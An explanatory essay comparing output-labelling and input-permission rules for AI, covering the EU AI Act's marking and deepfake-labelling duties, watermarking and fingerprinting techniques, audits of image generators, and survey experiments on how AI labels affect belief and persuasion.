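# Output transparency and input permission: two strategies for governing AI

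## The two strategies and how each is meant to work

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can apply to what a system produces or to what it takes in. For example, a stranger might find a photograph of a woman online and use an image generator to make a copy in which she stands somewhere she has never been. A label rule would allow this if someone marked the copy as AI-made. A permission rule would forbid it unless the woman had agreed to the use of her photograph.

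The label rule is an example of *output transparency*, which requires someone to disclose facts about what an AI system produces. The facts may concern one item, like the altered picture, or many decisions, like the rate at which a company's hiring software rejects women. The permission rule is an example of *input permission*, which allows an AI system to take or use something only if its holder or the law permits it. The input may be a book, a set of personal data, the pages of a website, or a *likeness*, meaning a person's recognisable face, body or voice.

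The two rules protect different people. The label helps the viewer, who might otherwise believe the picture. It does much less for the woman, because a labelled picture still shows her and can still humiliate her. Requiring her permission helps her, but it doesn't help the viewer if she agrees to the fake and nobody labels it. A law can contain both rules. A law that requires disclosure, forbids nothing and gives affected people no right to refuse is a *transparency-only regime*.

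### What an AI model takes in

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose numbers come from examples. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a company that wants to predict sales from its advertising budget. The first guess might be sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000, which is no better than random. A program measures the guess's error against past figures and adjusts the two numbers, arriving at something like sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500.

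A modern model has billions of such numbers, called weights, which start out random. The developer shows the model an example, measures how far off its answer is, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the answer, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are texts cut into "tokens" (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For many image generators, the developer adds random noise to a captioned picture and trains the model to predict the noise so that it can remove it.

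These examples are the training data. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion told the Copyright Office that they had trained it on a filtered subset of two billion captioned images. So the woman's photograph can enter an AI system by two routes. A user can upload it, as the stranger did, or a developer can have collected it from the web years earlier to train a model, in which case what remains of it is a slight shift in the model's weights. A permission rule can cover either route, but a rule that covers only uploads doesn't stop developers from training on the photograph.

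Governments also control computing power, another input to training. Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Development* mentions national-security export controls on AI infrastructure alongside rules on training data. Those controls address a different concern, namely which countries get to build powerful systems. The disputes discussed below are over works, personal data, likenesses and access to websites.

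### The disclosure chain

For the label on the altered photograph to do any good, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone makes the disclosure. The stranger, or the company behind the generator, attaches the label.
2. The disclosure is true. A real photograph with an "AI-made" label fails here.
3. It reaches somebody. The label is still there after people have copied and reposted the picture, and a viewer sees it.
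4. The viewer understands what it means.
5. The viewer or the discloser then behaves differently. The viewer doubts the picture or declines to pass it on, or the stranger, expecting the label to spoil the effect, never posts it.

Researchers worked out most of the theory behind transparency by studying food labels, school report cards and loan documents. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a cycle in which the law compels an organisation to publish information, people understand it and act on it, and the organisation notices their response and changes what it does. The paper distinguishes between policies that change behaviour and policies that achieve their purpose. If shoppers use nutrition labels to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy without reducing heart disease, which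 was the point of the law. The paper's main condition for success is that people get the information when and where they already make the choice, in a form that fits how they make it. People also need alternatives to choose from. American rules on labelling hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because most workers could not easily change jobs.

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international policies and judged disclosure policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive", but thought careful design could make them work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) went further in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, arguing that failure is inherent in the technique because success requires an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by law-makers, disclosers and readers. The length matters because every link in the chain must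 hold. If each of five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time.

They also explain why legislators keep choosing disclosure anyway. It costs the treasury almost nothing and doesn't regulate prices or products, and when it fails the obvious remedy is more disclosure. (The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the model for much later disclosure law, by 92 votes to none.) Disclosure can give people too much information in two ways. One is overload within a single notice. The warning that American police give to suspects averages 96 words, and one researcher they cite puts the most that listeners can process at under 75. The other is accumulation, since every notice competes for attention with all the others. A two-word label on a picture is short enough to avoid overload, but it still has to compete with every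 other notice.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Their argument also tends to understate the direct effect of disclosure on those who must disclose. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, reviewed the psychology and concluded that disclosure often leaves its readers much as they were but changes the behaviour of those who must disclose, for better or worse. For example, Fung and colleagues report that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures were published.

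The best-known success of labelling is now in doubt. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows in the late 1990s, and an influential early study found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the result with better data and methods and found that it did not hold up. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019), who wrote the original study, defended a decline relative to the rest of California but conceded that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Neighbouring counties are the more natural comparison, so this concession weakens the finding considerably. Labels may still work, but the restaurant grades are weak evidence that they do.

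Disclosure does not suit every hazard. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the example of mercury in food, where a ban fits better because some people would still eat the food if the mercury were only disclosed.

### Three gaps, and disclosure about inputs

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort the failures of disclosure into three gaps:

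- The *specification gap* lies between what a rule is for and the facts it demands. If the aim is to let the woman learn whether a developer trained on her photograph, a rule that the developer state whether its data include any personal information misses the aim even when everybody obeys.
- The *enforcement gap* lies between the duty on paper and any check that disclosures are made and accurate. American food labels, the usual model for AI disclosure, are a poor advertisement here. The Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.
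- The *impact gap* lies between publication and any change in what people or companies do. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame, reports of sesame as an ingredient went up, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty.

The specification gap comes before the first link in the chain, the enforcement gap covers the first two links, and the impact gap covers the remaining three. Shen and colleagues had training data in mind, but the three gaps apply just as well to a label on a picture or an audit of hiring software.

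Transparency about training data mixes the two strategies, because it applies disclosure to inputs. California and the EU both require developers to publish a *training-data summary*, a public description of the data behind a model, but such a rule doesn't require anyone to ask permission. Its value to the woman depends on whether it tells her enough to use a right she has under another law, and for that she would need to know whether the data includes her own photograph. Shen and colleagues use the term "membership access" for letting a person submit an item and get a yes or no answer to that question. They found no current policy that requires it.

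### The permission chain

Permission depends on fewer steps than transparency, and it fails at different points. The holder must be identifiable, know of the use, have a way to refuse, and be able to enforce the refusal.

Identifying whose permission is needed is awkward even for one photograph. The photographer usually owns the copyright, the woman has whatever rights the law gives her in her own likeness, and the two may disagree. It is much harder for millions of websites. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the U.S. Copyright Office that for a very significant portion of the text developers use, identifying the rights holders is essentially impossible. The firm invests in AI companies and was arguing against compulsory licences, so it had reasons to put the point strongly, but much of the web is anonymous.

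Input permission may be weakest where it relies on the woman knowing that a model trained on her photograph. Getting the model to reproduce something recognisably hers would give her some evidence, but failing to do so would tell her almost nothing, because a model may never reproduce a picture it trained on. This matters less if the developer obeys the rule, since a developer who cannot find the holder has to leave the photograph out, which protects her without her doing anything. If the developer ignores the rule, her protection depends entirely on her finding out.

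Rights also need enforcement. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) illustrate this with a cabbage patch in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. If Taney owns the patch and the bigger Marshall wants a cabbage, Marshall gets it unless the state steps in. Without state enforcement, even a right written into law leaves the matter to "might makes right".

### Opt-in, opt-out and payment without refusal

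The same article supplies the standard vocabulary for what "permission" can mean. Calabresi and Melamed start from the *entitlement*, the law's decision about which side of a conflict should win, and then ask how the law protects it. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the owner accepts, so the owner can refuse. Under a *liability rule*, anyone may take it by paying a value set by the state, even if the owner would have asked for more. A house has both kinds of protection, since a private buyer needs the owner's consent but a government that wants the land for a road can take it and pay compensation. Their third category, *inalienability*, covers entitlements that the law does not let people sell even if they want to. A law that voided any contract in which an actor permanently signed away the rights to his face would be a rule of this kind.

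*Opt-in*, where use is forbidden until the holder agrees, is a property rule in the full sense. *Opt-out*, where use is allowed until the holder objects, keeps the veto but gives the developer the initial entitlement to the woman's photograph. Bargaining over billions of items is expensive, and Calabresi and Melamed observe that where transactions are very expensive, the initial entitlement tends to stay where the law put it. If bargaining cost nothing, the starting point would matter little to who ends up using what. Because it is expensive, opt-in and opt-out can lead to opposite results for nearly everyone who does nothing, even though both let the holder refuse.

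When owners must be paid but cannot refuse, the arrangement is a liability rule, which copyright lawyers call a *compulsory licence*. India's government proposed one for AI in December 2025. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed and would owe the owners royalties set under statute. SFLC.in objects in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* that creators could neither opt in nor opt out, and that the plan has no safeguards for personality rights, the rights people hold in their own name and image. The woman in the photograph would therefore be no better off, even if the photographer were paid. The US Copyright Office has long been wary of compulsory licences and wants them only where a market cannot work. It also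 describes an intermediate form, the *extended collective licence*, in which an organisation that represents many owners negotiates for the whole class and binds everyone who does not opt out.

| Arrangement | If the holder stays silent | Can the holder refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No use | Yes | Holder and user, by agreement |
| Opt-out | Free use | Yes, by objecting | Nobody, unless the holder objects and then sells a licence |
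| Extended collective licence | Paid use | Yes, by leaving the scheme | The collecting organisation and users, by negotiation |
| Compulsory licence | Paid use | No | The state |

### Four questions about burden

Both chains consist of work that somebody has to do, and Calabresi and Melamed offer a rule of thumb for assigning it: where nobody can be sure that an activity is worth its harm, put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. They also point out that leaving a loss where it falls is itself a legal choice, since it entitles the person who caused the loss to walk away. Four questions show where a given rule has put the work:

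1. Who must act first?
2. Who notices a breach?
3. Who must prove it?
4. Who bears the loss if nobody does?

In the photograph example, a label rule requires the stranger or the generator's maker to act first. Viewers then have to notice any breach, which is hard because an unlabelled fake looks like an ordinary picture. A regulator or the woman has to prove it, and if neither does, she and whoever believed the picture bear the loss. An opt-in rule also requires the user to act first, by asking permission, but the woman has to notice and prove any breach, and she bears the loss. An opt-out rule leaves her with the same burdens and also requires her to act first, by objecting in time to companies she may never have heard of.

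## Mandatory marking and labelling of AI content in the EU and China

China and the EU now require labels on AI content. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels and place duties on online platforms. In the EU, the requirement comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It also requires visible and hidden signals, but it places no duty on platforms that merely carry other people's content, which is a large gap.

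Article 50 assigns separate duties to providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses one in its work. For example, the company behind an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes pictures with it is a deployer. Providers must *mark* content by putting a machine-readable signal into it, and deployers must *label* it with a notice that people can see or hear. These duties can also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output.

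### The duties in Article 50

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the EU's executive interprets the article. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the most detailed interpretation available.

A provider must design a chatbot so that people know, by the first exchange at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". One clear notice at the start is usually enough, though AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as making a booking, must also disclose whom it is acting for. The provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that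 people are dealing with AI, as with a coding assistant open only to professional developers, but not for a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. The law also exempts police systems that it authorises, such as an AI undercover agent, but not chatbots that the public uses to report crimes.

Deployers must also tell people when they are exposed to software that infers their emotions from their bodies or voices, or sorts them into categories such as age groups. A deployer could do this with a notice at the entrance to an exhibition room, for example. Article 50 doesn't require deployers to explain why they use the software.

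The marking duty covers text, images, audio and video made or altered by AI, but not computer code. The provider must both put a machine-readable mark in the output and make a way of detecting the mark available. The techniques must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take cost into account. Ordinary editing is exempt. In the European Commission's examples, removing red-eye, blurring a face or translating a text does not require a mark, but swapping a face, inserting a person into a scene or summarising an article does.

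The labelling duty for pictures, audio and video applies to *deepfakes*, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly. An invented person who could plausibly exist counts, as does an advertising image that makes a product look better than it is, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant, and the deployer has to consider whether children or elderly people in the likely audience might believe the content. The deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to perceive the label without any tool. In evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the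 work.

Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A quick grammar check isn't enough. Any newspaper with an editor can meet these conditions, so the requirement will mostly affect sites that publish AI text without reviewing it, which are probably the least likely to comply.

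### Who has to label the photograph

The picture of the woman standing somewhere she has never been is a deepfake under this definition, but the stranger who made it doesn't have to label it. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. He would lose the exemption if he regularly earned money from such pictures.

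The AI Act doesn't require the platform where he posts it to label it either, because the platform did not use the AI system. The guidelines "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels but don't require it. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the very largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures they may choose. Whether an ordinary viewer sees a label therefore depends on the platform and its policies. China addresses this gap by putting duties on platforms.

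The provider of the generator must still put a hidden mark in the picture. The mark can help the woman show that the picture is fake, but it can't identify who made it, because the Commission takes the view that data protection law rules out using information about the creator for marking. Labelling an unlawful picture doesn't make it lawful, and the woman keeps any rights she has under criminal law, data protection law and national law on personal images. The EU has also banned AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate imagery. The grace period for that ban ended on 2 December 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

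The EU's marking duty also covers generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026, but an amending law gave their providers until 2 December to add marks and detection. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Deepfakes made before August do not have to be labelled retroactively.

Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, together with the Commission's AI Office for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach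 can complain. The woman could therefore report a generator that leaves its pictures unmarked, but she would first have to work out which generator the stranger used, without the mark that would have identified it.

### How marks work and how they get lost

An image file can store text alongside its pixels, such as the date or the name of the program that made the picture. This text is called *metadata*. A generator can mark a picture by recording in its metadata that AI made it, and a detector only has to read the record. But anyone can edit or delete it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A screenshot also loses it, since it copies only what is on the screen.

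The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry consortium, maintains the C2PA standard, which adds a cryptographic signature to a file's metadata. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it and detect forged or altered metadata. The signature does not prevent deletion, and once a platform has stripped the metadata, nobody can tell from the file that it was ever signed.

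An *invisible watermark* is in the picture itself. One simple method changes the last binary digit of selected pixel values in a pattern that a matching program recognises. A brightness of 200 might become 201, which no viewer would notice. This method is fragile, because any processing that slightly changes the pixels can scramble their last digits. Hiding the pattern in the mathematical form that compression programs use to store a picture is sturdier but takes more computing. If a generator works by removing noise from a random starting pattern, its developer can also put the watermark in that pattern. Stripping the metadata removes none of these watermarks, but reading them requires the right algorithm or key. Meta has said publicly that it watermarks its images, but as of 2025 it had not released the model that detects the watermark.

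*Fingerprinting* leaves the content unchanged. The provider computes a short code from the picture and stores it in a database. To check a picture later, someone computes its code and looks for a match. YouTube finds copyrighted material this way. Fingerprinting can also recover metadata that a platform has stripped, but it only works for people with access to the database and for pictures stored there.

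Text in a chat window has no metadata or pixels to carry a mark, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the basic scheme. Before each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green words. The lists depend on the preceding words, so they keep changing and a reader notices nothing. A detector with the same key counts the green words.

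The count of green words is stronger evidence of marking in a long passage than in a short one. Suppose the lists are equal in size and 130 words in a 200-word passage are green. Unmarked text would have about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7. It would reach 130 or more by chance less than once in 50,000 passages, so the count is strong evidence that the passage is marked. A 20-word reply with the same proportion has 13 green words, but unmarked replies of that length have at least 13 about 13% of the time, so the count is almost no evidence of marking.

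If someone rewords the long passage and replaces half of its words, the new words are green only half the time. The expected count then drops from 130 to about 115, which one unmarked passage in fifty would reach by chance. The actual drop is larger, because replacing a word also changes the lists for the words that follow it.

Google has used a more elaborate version, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a watermark based on it for every Claude model released after 2 August 2026. The model draws several candidate words and puts them through a knockout tournament, in which scores derived from the key decide the winner. Nemecek and colleagues report that marks of this type largely survive light editing, while paraphrase and translation weaken them substantially. In their test on two models that anyone can download, the watermark affected the quality of prose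 no more than a change of random seed did. On computer code, it lowered correctness by three points in one model and had no measurable effect in the other. Detection in code was close to guessing, because there is often only one sensible next word, which leaves the key nothing to decide. Little is therefore lost by leaving code out of the marking duty.

A text watermark can mislead even when the detector works perfectly. It records that the model produced the words, so a person who writes an essay and has Claude polish it may end up with a marked essay. OpenAI, which built a text watermark and decided in 2024 not to release it, also worried about false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of human-written texts would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million such texts it checked.

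The alternative is a forensic detector, which looks for traces of AI in content that carries no planted signal. Only this kind of tool would help against a generator that doesn't mark its output. But according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), such detectors are not yet reliable enough, and no single marking technique meets all four of the Act's requirements.

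### What the Code of Practice adds, and who signed it

The Act leaves the choice of technique to providers. Companies that want more certainty can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by six independent experts and published on 10 June 2026. The authorities will check whether signatories follow the Code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show in its own way that its methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

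The Code is stricter than the guidelines on how to mark. The guidelines allow a single technique if it meets the four requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists what signatories take on:

- Images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs need two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, observes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the description of the metadata.
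- Plain text of more than 200 tokens needs a watermark, even though it is less reliable there. Shorter text needs nothing.
- Detection must be free of charge, with some exceptions. For plain text, the provider may for now restrict it to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and authorities.
- By 2 February 2027 providers must have a solution that makes their detection tools work together.
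- Deployers must use the EU's "AI" icon or an equivalent label, at the start of a video and again at intervals. End credits alone are not enough.

Adding a watermark beneath the metadata is a sensible response to platforms that strip metadata from files, but someone has to check for it. Article 50 requires information to reach people by the time of first exposure. For hidden marks, the European Commission takes this to mean the moment when a person decides to check the content and opens the detection tool. Someone who scrolls past the altered photograph never checks it, so in the disclosure chain the mark can exist and be true without reaching anyone.

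Interoperability matters because few people would try a dozen detectors on one picture. Companies have made some progress toward it. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's SynthID watermarking technology.

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's list of 18 November had 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers (some signed both). The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, whose image models many other companies build on. Neither xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, nor the image generator Midjourney was on the provider list. Not signing is not a breach, and the marking duty applies to both companies anyway if they offer their systems in the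 EU. The deployers include advertising agencies, Greek news sites, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. The deployer list is of little use for judging how the most worrying images will be labelled, because people who make deepfakes to deceive don't sign codes of practice.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the signatories' marks work as promised. Garina notes that common benchmarks don't exist yet, so providers will at first evaluate themselves. Nemecek and colleagues looked at Anthropic's assurances about its watermark, including that it survives light editing and identifies no user, and concluded that outsiders can verify almost none of them for the system that Anthropic runs. To test quality, they would need outputs from the same model with and without the watermark, and to test durability, they would need a detector that returns a score. The privacy assurance is even harder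 to check. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, but a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by seeing which key fits, and no experiment on the text would reveal this. Nemecek and colleagues don't accuse anyone of doing so, but they argue that neither the company nor its critics can prove their case without independent audits.

Watermarking has the same enforcement gap as food labelling, in a more technical form. An inspector can send a can of soup to a laboratory, but with a watermark the company holds the key, the detector and the unmarked version, so the authorities cannot check anything without its cooperation. They do have the power to demand information.

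### How many generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues audited 50 widely used image generators in 2025, more than a year before the duty began, so their figures describe voluntary practice, not compliance. They chose top results from Google Search and Apple's App Store, along with popular systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They generated at least two images with each system, one of "a PhD student" and one clear deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the files, the documentation and any public code for marks.

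Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models used a mark, compared with 11 of the other 40. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both. If a platform strips the metadata, only images from those eight systems keep an embedded mark, though four more systems used fingerprints that might recover the record. The true number of watermarks may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could only search for those with a public detector.

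Several systems built on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had an invisible watermark, apparently because the open-source software for those models includes one. Many others built on the same models had none that the researchers could detect. Article 50 places the marking duty on the system's provider, even if another company made the model, so the duty falls on many small app makers. Only 3 of the 40 systems from the search results and the App Store had a provider based in the EU.

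Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems (18%) put one on the deepfake, but five of those let the user remove it by ticking a box or buying a subscription, leaving four (8%) whose label the user couldn't simply switch off. Only two of the ten large companies with their own models added a label, though some refused to make the picture of Trump, which protects the person shown better than a label would.

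These figures are old for this field. Since then, most of the large providers have signed the Code, and the share of generators that mark their output has probably risen. Visible labels, which ordinary viewers see, have weaker backing because the law requires professional users, not the generator's provider, to add them.

### What a missing label tells the viewer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the 100 images in someone's feed are AI-made and that 6 of those 20 carry a label. Of the 94 images without a label, 14 are AI-made, or about 15%. So when the viewer sees that an image has no label, the chance that it is AI-made falls by only about five points, from 20% to 15%.

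In general, if a share *a* of images is AI-made, a share *r* of those carries a label and nobody labels real images as AI-made, then the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is *a*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *ar*). With *a* at 20%, this gives:

| Share of AI images with a label | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 8% | 18.7% |
| 30% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

The 8% in the top row is the share of generators in the audit with labels that users can't switch off. It is only a rough stand-in for the share of AI images that carry a label, but it suggests that a missing label was weak evidence in 2025 that an image was real. Labelling has to become nearly universal before a viewer can safely treat an unlabelled image as real.

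The table is still too favourable to labelling because it treats all AI images alike. People who want to deceive have more reason to remove a label than people who make birthday cards. Suppose 5 of the 20 AI images are meant to deceive and none of the five has a label. They make up 5% of the whole feed and 5.3% of the unlabelled images (5 out of 94). With labelling, an unlabelled image is therefore slightly more likely to be a deliberate deception than an image picked at random from the feed. Viewers who take the absence of a label as reassurance will be wrong about the images that do the most harm, though whether people do this is a question for experiments.

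## Experiments on what AI labels change in readers and viewers

Researchers usually test AI labels with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to see the same content with or without a label, then compare the answers. Most of these studies recruit volunteers from online panels, whose reactions may not match the wider public's. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) avoided this problem by using a panel that recruits people at random from Britain's postal addresses.

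In mid-2024, researchers had 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. The article looked like a BBC News page, and for about half of the readers it ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author. The researchers also varied whether the article argued for the policy or gave both sides, and whether people first read a short explanation of generative AI. They tested every combination of these conditions, which is called a factorial design.

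The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating it a point lower. It also slightly lowered interest in learning more about the policy. Support for basic income (a difference of 0.022 points on a five-point scale, well within chance) and general worry about misinformation online barely changed.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the label is for. An "AI-generated" notice on the altered photograph of the woman could show a viewer where the picture came from, help him work out that she was never in that place, or keep the picture from changing what he thinks of her. An AI label states only the origin, so the other two aims depend on what people infer from it. The experiments suggest that labels convey origin well, make people doubt true and false content alike, and weaken the content's influence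 partly or not at all.

### Knowing the origin

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some readers saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, others a label naming a human policy expert, and others no label. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Without a label, 31% guessed that AI had written the message, 39% guessed a human and the rest were unsure, so the AI label gave most readers information they would not have guessed.

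*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which some people watched a deepfake straight after a warning that it was one. Between 60% and 82% of them, depending on the experiment, agreed that it was fake. Fewer than half of those who agreed mentioned the warning as a reason. Most pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, which is worrying because such flaws are disappearing.

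### Judging the truth

The wording of a label matters. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels about how content was made with labels about whether it might mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading.

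In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. A label calling the image "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and one calling it "false" by 0.23, although the gap between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label that identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, to about the 37th percentile.

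The labels changed behaviour less than belief. In both experiments, the plain AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI reduced sharing and liking. The EU's labelling duty concerns the origin of content, so it requires the kind of label that lowered belief a little and left sharing about the same.

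Every image in these experiments was misleading, so a drop in belief could mean that viewers judged better or merely that they doubted more. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on true and false headlines from humans and AI, with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label lowered perceived accuracy and willingness to share in every case. Readers didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had done all the work. Lin and Zhang found in an experiment with 433 people that disclosure reduced the credibility of correct science posts.

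A meta-analysis of 31 studies by Kim, Lee and Park found that people rated news as slightly less credible when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written. The difference was larger when a human had actually written the article, so a false AI label seems to reduce credibility more than a correct one.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, came closest to a direct test of judgement. They asked 1,354 people in the US and EU whether the claims in news posts were true. Some of the posts had real photographs and some had AI-made images, and each kind accompanied both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on the AI images, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Compared with the group that saw no labels, the two groups with labels behaved as follows:

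- They rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often. Across these posts, people judged correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.
- They accepted true claims with AI images less often.
- They accepted false claims with real photographs more often.
- They judged true claims with real photographs about the same.

People seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating labelled claims as false and unlabelled ones as true. To see whether this helped overall, the researchers calculated each person's sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims the person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts a share into standard deviations. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards either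 answer, that means getting about 59% right without labels and about 58% with them. People were therefore very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when labels were present, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

The true claims with AI images were partly artificial, because the researchers couldn't find enough real examples and rewrote captions to make them true. News agencies rarely illustrate true stories with AI images. The problem with real photographs is more serious, because a genuine picture with a false caption is still a common way to mislead people.

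Some viewers take a missing label as a sign that content is authentic, at least for images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw imperfect labelling believed false claims with AI images more often than people who saw correct labelling. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, so it may be particular to images.

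### Resisting influence

Gallegos and colleagues measured influence directly by having readers rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference. The estimated rise was 0.11 points larger with the label than without one (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Judgements of accuracy and intentions to share didn't differ significantly either.

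Some earlier work suggests that AI labels do have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI than when the same arguments were attributed to a human, especially a human expert. These judgements don't measure persuasion directly, since people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion. The experiment also compared AI labels with human labels, but under a labelling law human-written text would normally have no label, so the difference between an AI label and no label matters more for policy. The null result has limits too. The label credited an *expert* AI model, which is more flattering than "AI-generated" alone, and the messages were factual arguments about issues on which few people had firm views.

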